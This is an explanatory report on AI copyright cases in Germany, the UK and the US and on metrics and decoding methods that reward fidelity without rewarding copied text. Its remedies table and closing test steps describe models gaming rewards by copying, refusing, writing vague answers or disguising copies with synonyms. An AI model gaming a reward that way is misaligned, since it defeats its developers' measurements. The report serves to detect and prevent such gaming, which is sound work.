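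Dow Jones and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity, an AI search engine, in 2024. They argued that its answers substitute for their journalism and cited its invitation to users to "skip the links." In August 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case or move it out of New York. The ruling concerned which court could hear the case and did not address how similar the answers were to the articles. *The New York Times* also sued Perplexity in December 2025.

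On October 29, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked the court in *The New York Times*' case against OpenAI for permission to file a brief supporting neither side. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports the foundation's position that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

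### Song lyrics and melodies recited from memory

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court issued the clearest ruling on text that a model reproduces from memory. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA complained that the chatbot, which used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple questions.

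The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers. According to PwC's *LG München*, it concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It therefore inferred that OpenAI's models had stored them. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court found two reproductions, one in the model and another in the answer the user received.

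OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining. The court accepted that it covers copies made to assemble training data, but held that it does not cover storing whole lyrics in a model. De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* puts the boundary at memorization. On this view, a developer may analyze a song to learn how German lyrics work, but needs permission if the model can then reproduce the song.

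The court held OpenAI responsible rather than its users, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed and trained the models, while the users' prompts were simple. Small changes to the wording did not help OpenAI's case, because the original elements remained recognizable, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. The court rejected a separate claim that OpenAI had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists an appeal at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and the appeal was still undecided in August, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026).

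By then GEMA had won again, this time against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. The same Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favor on July 31, 2026. The case concerned the music of well-known songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5," but not their lyrics, according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*. The court's order, published by Gesetze Bayern (2026), covers five works and the chorus of a sixth, and names versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model.

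PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* reports that the judges made their own musicological comparison of the generated songs with the originals. They found that both the outputs and the stored model infringed copyright. They ordered Suno to stop using the six works at issue for training, storing them in the model, and offering that model in Germany.

Suno had trained its model in the United States, so the Munich judges also applied American fair use law. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* reports that the judges decided all four factors against Suno, in part because the outputs were substantially similar to the songs and could harm the market for them. An American court would not have to follow this reading of fair use. The law firm CMS also points out that the judgment is not final.

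### American rulings without recited works

The Munich judges had to distinguish their case from two American rulings in June 2025 that reached the opposite result. Neither American case involved outputs that reproduced much of a plaintiff's work.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, and Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if they had. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated copies.

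Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* for Meta. Tests designed to make the Llama models recite the plaintiffs' books had produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. The plaintiffs argued that AI-written books could flood the market and reduce demand for their own. Chhabria took this argument seriously but found that they had presented almost no evidence for it. He stressed that his ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

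The experts' finding on recitation depended on whose books they tested. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had barely memorized *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey. The same model could recite most of the first Harry Potter book, but J. K. Rowling was not a plaintiff.

*The New York Times*'s 2023 complaint against Microsoft and OpenAI included 100 examples in which GPT-4 was given the beginning of an article and continued it with long passages nearly identical to the original. OpenAI objected that ordinary users don't prompt a chatbot this way. Even if OpenAI is right, the model could have memorized the articles, but the objection could affect how much harm the court attributes to the chatbot. In the Munich case, the chatbot reproduced lyrics in response to simple questions about the songs.

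The *Times* and other news publishers now assert claims over 10.8 million works. OpenAI and Microsoft have asked the judge to rule that training on these works was fair use. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the publishers oppose this, arguing that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles. The judge had not yet decided in early November 2026.

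A company can also lose a copyright case without showing anyone the copied text. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool with material based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law. The tool pointed users to judges' opinions and did not reproduce the headnotes. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that a federal appeals court still ruled against Ross. The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but lawyers expect it to be cited in generative AI cases.

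### Images and the question of whether a model contains copies

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. The remaining question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

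In November 2025, Justice Joanna Smith ruled that the model was not an infringing copy. She accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be one. But training had only adjusted the numbers in this model, and on the evidence before her, the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won a narrow trademark claim because some early versions had generated pictures with Getty's watermark. The next month, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright question.

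A week after Smith's ruling, the Munich court decided that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics. In the Suno case, it compared a model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, according to *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) in The Freelance, a newsletter for journalists. These files discard some of the original and store the rest as numbers that a person can't read directly, but they are still copies. The article describes a direct contradiction with the London ruling.

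The rulings may conflict partly because the courts had different evidence. The Munich judges had lyrics and melodies that the models had reproduced, while Getty had withdrawn its claim about outputs. The comparison with a JPEG also suits some works better than others, because a JPEG file reliably reproduces its picture, while a language model can usually recite only a small share of its training data. A model could therefore contain a copy of one song and not of another, even if it trained on both.

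The courts still seem to disagree about the law. Smith gave weight to how the model works and what its numbers represent, while the Munich judges cared about whether someone could get the work back out of the model. The question is open in the United States, where a California judge in 2024 let a group of artists pursue a claim that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of their pictures, without deciding whether it does.

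If only the output can infringe, a company could avoid infringement by filtering out recited text. But if the model is itself a copy, a company could infringe by storing it on a server in Germany, even if users never see the text. Training a model not to recite, as Chen, Brahman and colleagues did, would not necessarily prevent this, because the text can remain in the model. It would make a claim harder to prove, though, since the Munich court inferred what the models had stored from what they produced.

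The CJEU may not settle this soon. At the hearing in *Like Company*, a judge asked Google whether it acknowledged a risk that its models memorize text. Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News reports that Google's lawyer could not rule it out completely, but said there was no evidence that Gemini had reproduced specific articles. Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He added that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training, though some of his views on training are provisional.

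### Code without its author's name

*Doe v. GitHub*, the best-known lawsuit over AI-generated code, was mainly about missing credits. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code. Anyone may reuse much of that code, but only if they keep the author's name and the license with the copy.

The programmers relied on Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits intentionally removing copyright management information from a copyrighted work. They said that Copilot produced code similar to theirs without that information. In 2024 a district judge dismissed the claim because they had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also rejected the claim on September 16, 2026, according to *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*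 (Mullin, 2026). Mullin works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief on the winning side.

The appeal concerned the removal of credits, not whether similar code infringes copyright. It therefore doesn't settle how a court would rule if a programmer sued over near-copies of public software like those Ding and colleagues found.

### Why overlap scores are a poor guide to the law

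Copyright law applies different criteria from the measures researchers use to detect copying. The table compares the two for outputs that someone publishes in the United States without asking permission.

| Output | Words shared with the source | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A US federal court's opinion, in full | All | Lawful, because it has no copyright |
| One sentence from a novel, quoted in a review | All | Usually lawful |
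| A recent news article, in full | All | Usually infringes |
| A translation of the whole article | Almost none | Usually infringes |
| A paraphrase that follows the article paragraph by paragraph | Few | May infringe |
| A brief report of the same facts in a new order | Few | Lawful |

An overlap filter set to catch a copied article would also flag a copied court opinion or a quotation, and it would miss a translation or a close paraphrase. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the score doesn't reflect who owns the text, what the copier used it for or whether the shared words express anything original.

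Coverage also uses the wrong denominator for many legal questions, because it measures copying as a share of the output, while a court usually cares more about how much of the original the copier took. In *Harper & Row*, the 300 copied words made up about 13% of the magazine's 2,250-word article and only 0.15% of Ford's manuscript. Both percentages are low, but the magazine still lost because of which words it had taken.

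The length of the match is no more reliable. EU law gives publishers no claim over individual words or "very short extracts" from their articles, but it doesn't define "very short." Pham and colleagues' five-word cutoff is sensible for studying how a model copies, but five words of a weather report and five words of a poem differ in originality.

Likeness scores for pictures can measure something that copyright doesn't protect. ArcFace compares faces, but the copyright in a portrait covers the photographer's choices, such as the lighting and framing. A new picture of the same person from another angle could score high without borrowing any of those choices. (The person in the picture may have other rights.) A drawing that copied the photograph's composition but showed a stranger's face would score low and might still infringe.

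The comparison of code behavior that Meeus and colleagues used goes beyond what copyright covers. US copyright protects a program's text and some of its structure, but not the method it carries out. If a model memorizes a function and rewrites it in different code, the result may be lawful even though it does exactly the same thing. Companies usually have to rely on patents or trade secrets to protect the method.

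Overlap scores are still useful evidence. A long exact match can help prove copying, as it did with the lyrics in Munich. The scores can also measure how often a system copies, which would matter under Szpunar's test. He thinks a provider generally infringes a publisher's right to make its articles available when a chatbot's answers *systematically* reproduce the publisher's expression in a recognizable way. A test with thousands of questions could show this, though a single answer can't.

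A training reward can change that rate across all of a model's answers, but no court appears to have examined one. None of these rulings depended on whether a developer had rewarded its model for agreeing with a source. The courts looked at the training data, the stored model, the outputs and how the companies obtained the works.

The reasoning in some of the cases could apply to rewards. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible partly because it had designed and trained the models, and choosing a reward is part of training. Under Szpunar's test, a publisher might argue that a company had not taken credible measures against copying if its reward made its chatbot copy more. The company could answer by showing that it had penalized copied words. But if the penalty only taught the chatbot to paraphrase each article sentence by sentence, readers might still not need the original.

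## Ways to score fidelity without paying for duplication

Researchers in paraphrasing and text simplification ran into the copying problem years before anyone trained a chatbot with a faithfulness reward. A correct paraphrase or simplification usually shares many words with its source. BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, can therefore give a high score to a system that returns its input unchanged. *Action Controlled Paraphrasing* (2024) still warns that a simple copy can do well on BLEU.

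### Subtracting overlap with the source

Sun and Zhou (2012), in *Joint Learning of a Dual SMT System for Paraphrase Generation*, proposed a score called iBLEU that subtracts the output's overlap with the source:

$$\text{iBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU}(c, r) - (1-\alpha)\,\text{BLEU}(c, s)$$

Here $c$ is the output, $r$ the reference paraphrases and $s$ the source. A lower $\alpha$ penalizes copying more.

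Suppose a copy of the source has a BLEU score of 0.6 against the reference and 1.0 against the source, while a paraphrase scores 0.45 against the reference and 0.3 against the source. BLEU against the reference alone favors the copy. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, the copy's iBLEU is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.28, and the paraphrase's is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.30, so the paraphrase scores slightly higher. If $\alpha$ were above about 0.82, the copy would score higher.

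Sun and Zhou used iBLEU to tune a system that paraphrased English by translating it into Chinese and back. Two annotators then rated 100 paraphrases from each version of the system, for a total of 200 ratings.

| Tuning | BLEU against references | BLEU against source | Rated almost the same as the source | Rated unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separately trained translators | 27.2 | 35.4 | 12.5% | 11.5% |
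| BLEU alone ($\alpha$ = 1) | 30.8 | 53.5 | 31.0% | 8.0% |
| $\alpha$ = 0.9 | 28.3 | 48.1 | 11.5% | 10.0% |
| $\alpha$ = 0.8 | 27.4 | 35.6 | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| $\alpha$ = 0.7 | 23.3 | 26.3 | 4.5% | 17.5% |

Tuning for BLEU alone made the system copy much more, even though BLEU compared its output only with the references. An $\alpha$ of 0.8 removed the extra copying, along with most of the improvement in BLEU. Values below 0.6 made the output incomprehensible. Sun and Zhou recommend values from 0.7 to 0.9, depending on the use.

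Researchers still use iBLEU, and it is the main score in *Action Controlled Paraphrasing*. But *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (2022) pointed out that nobody had thoroughly tested how reliable paraphrase scores were.

A newer variant, BERT-iBLEU, needs no reference answer. It takes a weighted harmonic mean of the output's similarity in meaning to the source and one minus its BLEU score against the source. An exact copy makes the second number zero, so its overall score is zero even though it preserves the meaning. *SMCLM* (2025) uses this score and a close relative. Both would probably give similar scores to the true and false paraphrases of the bridge story, because neither checks facts.

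### Scoring the changes

In 2016, Wei Xu and colleagues introduced SARI, a score for text simplification that compares the changes a system makes with the changes in human-written references. It scores the words the system kept, added and deleted separately, then averages the three scores. The scores for kept and added words are F1 scores, which fall for both wrong choices and omissions. The deletion score is the share of deletions that the references support.

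Suppose the source is "The bridge is impassable to trucks" and the reference is "The bridge is closed to trucks." The table shows scores for four outputs under a simplified version of SARI that counts only single words and uses one reference. The full version also counts sequences of up to four words and can use several references.

| Output | Kept | Added | Deleted | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
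| The bridge is impassable to trucks (copy) | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| The bridge is closed to trucks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The bridge is shut to trucks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The bridge is open to trucks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

The copy, the "shut" version and the "open" version each share five of their six words with the reference, so plain word overlap scores them equally. SARI ranks the copy last, but it gives "shut" and "open" the same score because neither word is in the reference. The false sentence therefore scores higher than the true copy.

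*LENS* (2022) reports a similar problem on real sentences. The researchers scored unchanged copies along with sentences they had damaged by dropping 10% of the words, scrambling 5% of them or inserting a period in the middle. SARI penalized the copies but ranked the damaged sentences above them. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, ranked some of the copied or damaged sentences above human simplifications.

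Opinions of SARI are mixed. *ASSET* (2020) found that it might not suit simplifications that combine several kinds of rewriting. But in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (2023), SARI matched the results of human reading-comprehension tests better than the other scores. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports that SARI was also the main automatic score in a competition to rewrite medical abstracts in plain language. The organizers used the original SARI software because a popular alternative gives significantly different scores for some passages, and they knew of no evidence that the alternative matches human judgments.

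SARI has also served as a training reward. *Simple and Effective Text Simplification* describes a 2017 system by Zhang and Lapata that combined it with BLEU and similarity to the source. BLEU and source similarity can reward the copying that SARI penalizes.

### Six remedies compared

The table compares the main approaches to the problem.

| Approach | Example | What it needs | How a model can still game it |
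|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract overlap with the source | iBLEU | A weight that suits the task | Refuse, write something vague or swap in synonyms |
| Compare systems at equal levels of copying | Effective faithfulness | Control systems that copy different amounts | Disguise copied text with small changes |
| Score against a held-out target | Copy-paste score, anchored evaluation | A second correct example for each input | Copy anyway, if the source is closer to the target than the model's own attempts |
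| Make doing the task a condition for reward | Product reward for image editors | A reliable judge of whether the output does the task | Do just enough to satisfy the judge |
| Credit only what is not copied | Authored-Sentence Credit | A checker, and a way to divide the output into parts | Paraphrase very closely or add irrelevant facts |
| Block long matches at output | Filter on word sequences | A searchable index of the text to protect | Reproduce the text with small changes |

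The best choice depends partly on whether the task ever calls for exact copying. Subtracting overlap and crediting only authored sentences both discourage a model from quoting a drug dose or a statute. Scoring against a held-out target avoids this problem because it rewards copying wherever the correct answer contains the source's words. But the target is only one of many possible answers, and collecting a second correct example for each input can be expensive.

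Giving credit for fidelity only when the model has done the task works best when a judge can assess the two separately. In image editing, for example, a judge can see whether a car has turned red without checking the rest of the picture. For a summary, the judge has to decide whether the model picked the important points, which is at least as hard as checking the facts.

Comparing systems at equal levels of copying helps a developer choose between training methods, but it doesn't provide a reward for a single output. Pham and colleagues came close to turning the comparison into a reward when they trained on pairs of answers with the same share of copied words, but copying still rose.

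Combining remedies could fix some of their weaknesses. If a judge first had to accept an answer as a real attempt at the question, a model could no longer benefit from refusing to answer to avoid a copy penalty. Pham and colleagues did not test that combination.

### Filters that block exact matches

An output filter blocks verbatim copying as the model writes, without changing the reward or the model. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces one called MemFree. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a sequence of, say, ten tokens that appears in the training data. If so, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

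Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text every time the model generates a token would be too slow, so MemFree stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags one that isn't there. For an 800-gigabyte collection, a filter with every ten-token sequence took up 40.5 gigabytes. Keeping only sequences that occurred more than once, which models are most likely to memorize, reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes.

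Filtering guarantees that the output will never contain a stored sequence. The guarantee covers only the sequences in the index, so the smaller filter can let through a passage that appeared only once in the training data. The developer also has to choose the sequence length. Longer sequences avoid blocking common phrases but let more copied text through.

The guarantee also doesn't cover near-copies. A filter on ten-token sequences allows any copied run of nine, so a text could share 90% of its tokens with the original and still pass. Ippolito and colleagues found that models often made such small changes without being asked, producing text that a reader would recognize as the original.

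More recent tests suggest that strict filtering also makes the text worse. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) tested MemFree on three large models, using passages from 16 copyrighted novels. Each model was paired with two smaller ones trained only on openly licensed text, to measure how much of the gap in copying between them MemFree closed. It closed at least 75% of the gap in only one of the six pairings, and in that one only 37% of the facts in the filtered model's biographies were correct. The paper's own method reached 53% with at least the same reduction in copying. However, the version of MemFree tested checked each output against a single retrieved passage, so a complete index might have blocked more.

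A developer could fill the same kind of filter with the documents in the prompt. This would stop a model from copying its input word for word, but it would also block any long quotation the user asked for.

### Near access-freeness

To win a copyright case, an author generally has to show that the other side had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this into a mathematical condition called near access-freeness. It compares a model with a "safe" model that never had access to a particular work $C$. The model satisfies the condition if, for every such work, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$ it can produce,

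$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\text{safe}_C(y \mid x)} \le k$$

where $p$ gives the model's probabilities and $k$ is a limit measured in bits. No output can then be more than $2^k$ times as likely as it would be under the safe model. The same limit applies to the total probability of all outputs that are substantially similar to $C$:

$$p(\text{similar to } C \mid x) \le 2^k\, \text{safe}_C(\text{similar to } C \mid x)$$

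If the safe model has a chance of $2^{-100}$ of writing something close to a certain poem, a $k$ of 10 keeps the real model's chance at or below $2^{-90}$. A $k$ of 100 would give no protection, because it would allow a chance as high as 1.

Training a separate safe model for every work would take too much compute, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two, put each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

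Suppose each model recites a work from its own half of the data 50% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the other. Neither model can produce the other's memorized work, so the lower of their two probabilities is zero for each work, and the combined model never recites either one. Rescaling doubles the probability of everything else, so $k$ is 1.

Each model learns from only half the data, and the system has to run both. If the models differ on most outputs, the rescaling factor is large and the guarantee becomes weak. If a work appears in up to $m$ documents, the method needs up to $m+1$ models.

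Calculating the combined probabilities for whole texts or pictures can also be impractical. In a second version, a model trained on all the data produces an output, and the system rejects it and tries again if that model was more than $2^k$ times as likely to produce it as either half-model. If the system rejects half of all outputs, it needs two attempts on average, and the guaranteed limit rises by one bit.

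Vyas and colleagues tested the second version on small photographs. They added many copies of two pictures to the training data, and an ordinary model reproduced both. Their system rejected 3.5% of that model's outputs, and none of the 2,000 images it then produced was a copy. The limit was high, at about 501 bits, but it still rules out exact copies for practical purposes, because they estimated that a safe model would produce one of these pictures with a probability of only about $2^{-7680}$. The guarantee is much weaker for recognizable variations, which a safe model is more likely to produce by chance.

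In a test, the combined model predicted new text slightly better than either half-model. The researchers didn't compare it with a model trained on all the data, so it's unclear how much splitting the data worsens predictions.

Near access-freeness protects against memorization but not against copying from the prompt. If the prompt contains an article, the safe model can repeat it, so the real model may too without breaking the limit. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor. But a chatbot that fetches news articles and repeats them could stay within the limit, and publishers are suing over that kind of copying.

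### Objections to the guarantee

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model built by the splitting method can still recite a work word for word. Its example uses an artificial training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas. Given that description, the half-model that trained on the work gives it a probability of 1 and everything else zero. Suppose the other half-model gives the work a probability of $10^{-30}$. Taking the lower of the two probabilities for each output leaves $10^{-30}$ for the work and zero for everything else, so after rescaling, the work has a probability of 1.

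This is consistent with the theorem because the splitting method doesn't fix $k$ in advance. For this prompt, $k$ is about 100 bits, which is large enough to allow the copy. But fixing $k$ isn't enough, because each answer can still reveal up to $k$ bits of the training data. Cohen constructs a model that satisfies the condition but leaks all of its training data over many prompts.

Both models are contrived, and Cohen accepts that the condition may offer useful protection in many ordinary settings. He also cites an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi in which repeated attempts raised the chance of copying a particular picture from 0.4% to 13.6%. But they had changed the algorithm, so the result doesn't strictly apply to the original.

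The legal reasoning is also in doubt. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees, and thinks the condition can help only by making similar outputs rare, since it provides no defense once a model has produced one.

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that such conditions restrict uses that the law allows, such as quoting a work in the public domain, but can miss a protected passage that appears in many documents. If both halves of the training data quote the same page of a novel, both models can memorize it, and taking the lower of their two probabilities won't remove it.

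Deleting duplicate files isn't enough to prevent this, because reviews, parodies and fan sites can all contain parts of a work. Cohen thinks experts could sort a collection of tens of thousands of items this way, but calls the task hopeless for a large general model's training data. Famous books, which models memorize most completely, are probably also the hardest to confine to one half.

Cohen's alternative starts from $\beta$, the chance that a user would produce something similar to a certain book with a model that never saw it. If training satisfies differential privacy, so that no single work can change the resulting model much, the chance of copying with the real model is at most about $e^{\varepsilon} N \beta$, where $N$ is the number of copyrighted works in the data and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stricter privacy. Unlike near access-freeness, this bound holds for any number of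 prompts. But with $\varepsilon$ at 5 and 200,000 works, $\beta$ must be below about three in a billion to keep the risk below one in ten. Cohen guesses that a careful user might manage between one in a million and one in a billion, and he considers the result mostly theoretical. The method also needs data in which no protected passage appears twice.

### Staying close to a licensed model

He and colleagues avoid splitting the data by using a small model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text as the safe model. For each token, they mix its probabilities $p_s$ with those of a stronger ordinary model, $p_r$:

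$$p^* \propto p_s^{\,w}\; p_r^{\,1-w}$$

The method uses the smallest weight $w$ that keeps the mixture within a set distance of the safe model. Any unused distance carries over to later tokens, and a prompt that looks memorized starts with a smaller allowance.

Suppose only two words could come next. The ordinary model has memorized the passage and gives its next word a probability of 0.99, while the safe model gives that word 0.01. With $w$ at 0.5, the mixture gives each of the two words a probability of 0.5. The chance of reciting 50 such words in a row falls from about 61% to less than one in a trillion.

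For Llama 3.1 70B paired with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, the method closed at least 75% of the copying gap and made generation only about 1.1 times slower. The mixture's writing scored 4.0 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.0 for the safe model alone. In the mixture's biographies, 53% of the facts were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model.

The main version limits only the average distance from the safe model, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting the distance for every output. A stricter version produced more fluent text but more factual errors. The method also depends on the licensed collection containing no unlicensed material. Cohen points out that even a properly licensed parody can contain passages from a work whose owner never agreed to other copies.

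### Testing a reward before training

A developer can find many of these problems before training begins. The test in *LENS*, which checked how a score ranked deliberately bad outputs, is a good model. A similar test for a training reward could have four steps.

1. Score a copy baseline, an empty answer such as "Something happened to the harbor bridge," and a refusal to answer a question that the source does answer. Compare them with good outputs and with what the model currently writes. A copy that scores below a perfect answer can still win in training if it scores above the model's usual attempts.

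2. Have the untrained model write several outputs for each input, and plot reward against the share of copied words. Compare only outputs for the same input, since an easy question can raise both numbers. Suppose four answers copy 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of their words and earn 0.86, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92. At that rate, copying everything would earn 0.1 more than copying nothing. People should then check some of the low-scoring paraphrases, to see whether they contain errors or the reward is biased against new wording.

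3. Track copying, length and refusals throughout training, with limits set in advance. Count refusals separately for questions that the source answers and questions that it doesn't. Include a measure of copying that allows gaps between matching words, so that an occasional synonym can't hide a copied passage.

4. Judge the trained model with a judge that played no part in its training. First give that judge pairs of answers with the same content, one copied and one paraphrased, to see whether it prefers copies. If the reward keeps rising while this judge and a sample of human readers see no improvement, the model is probably exploiting the reward.
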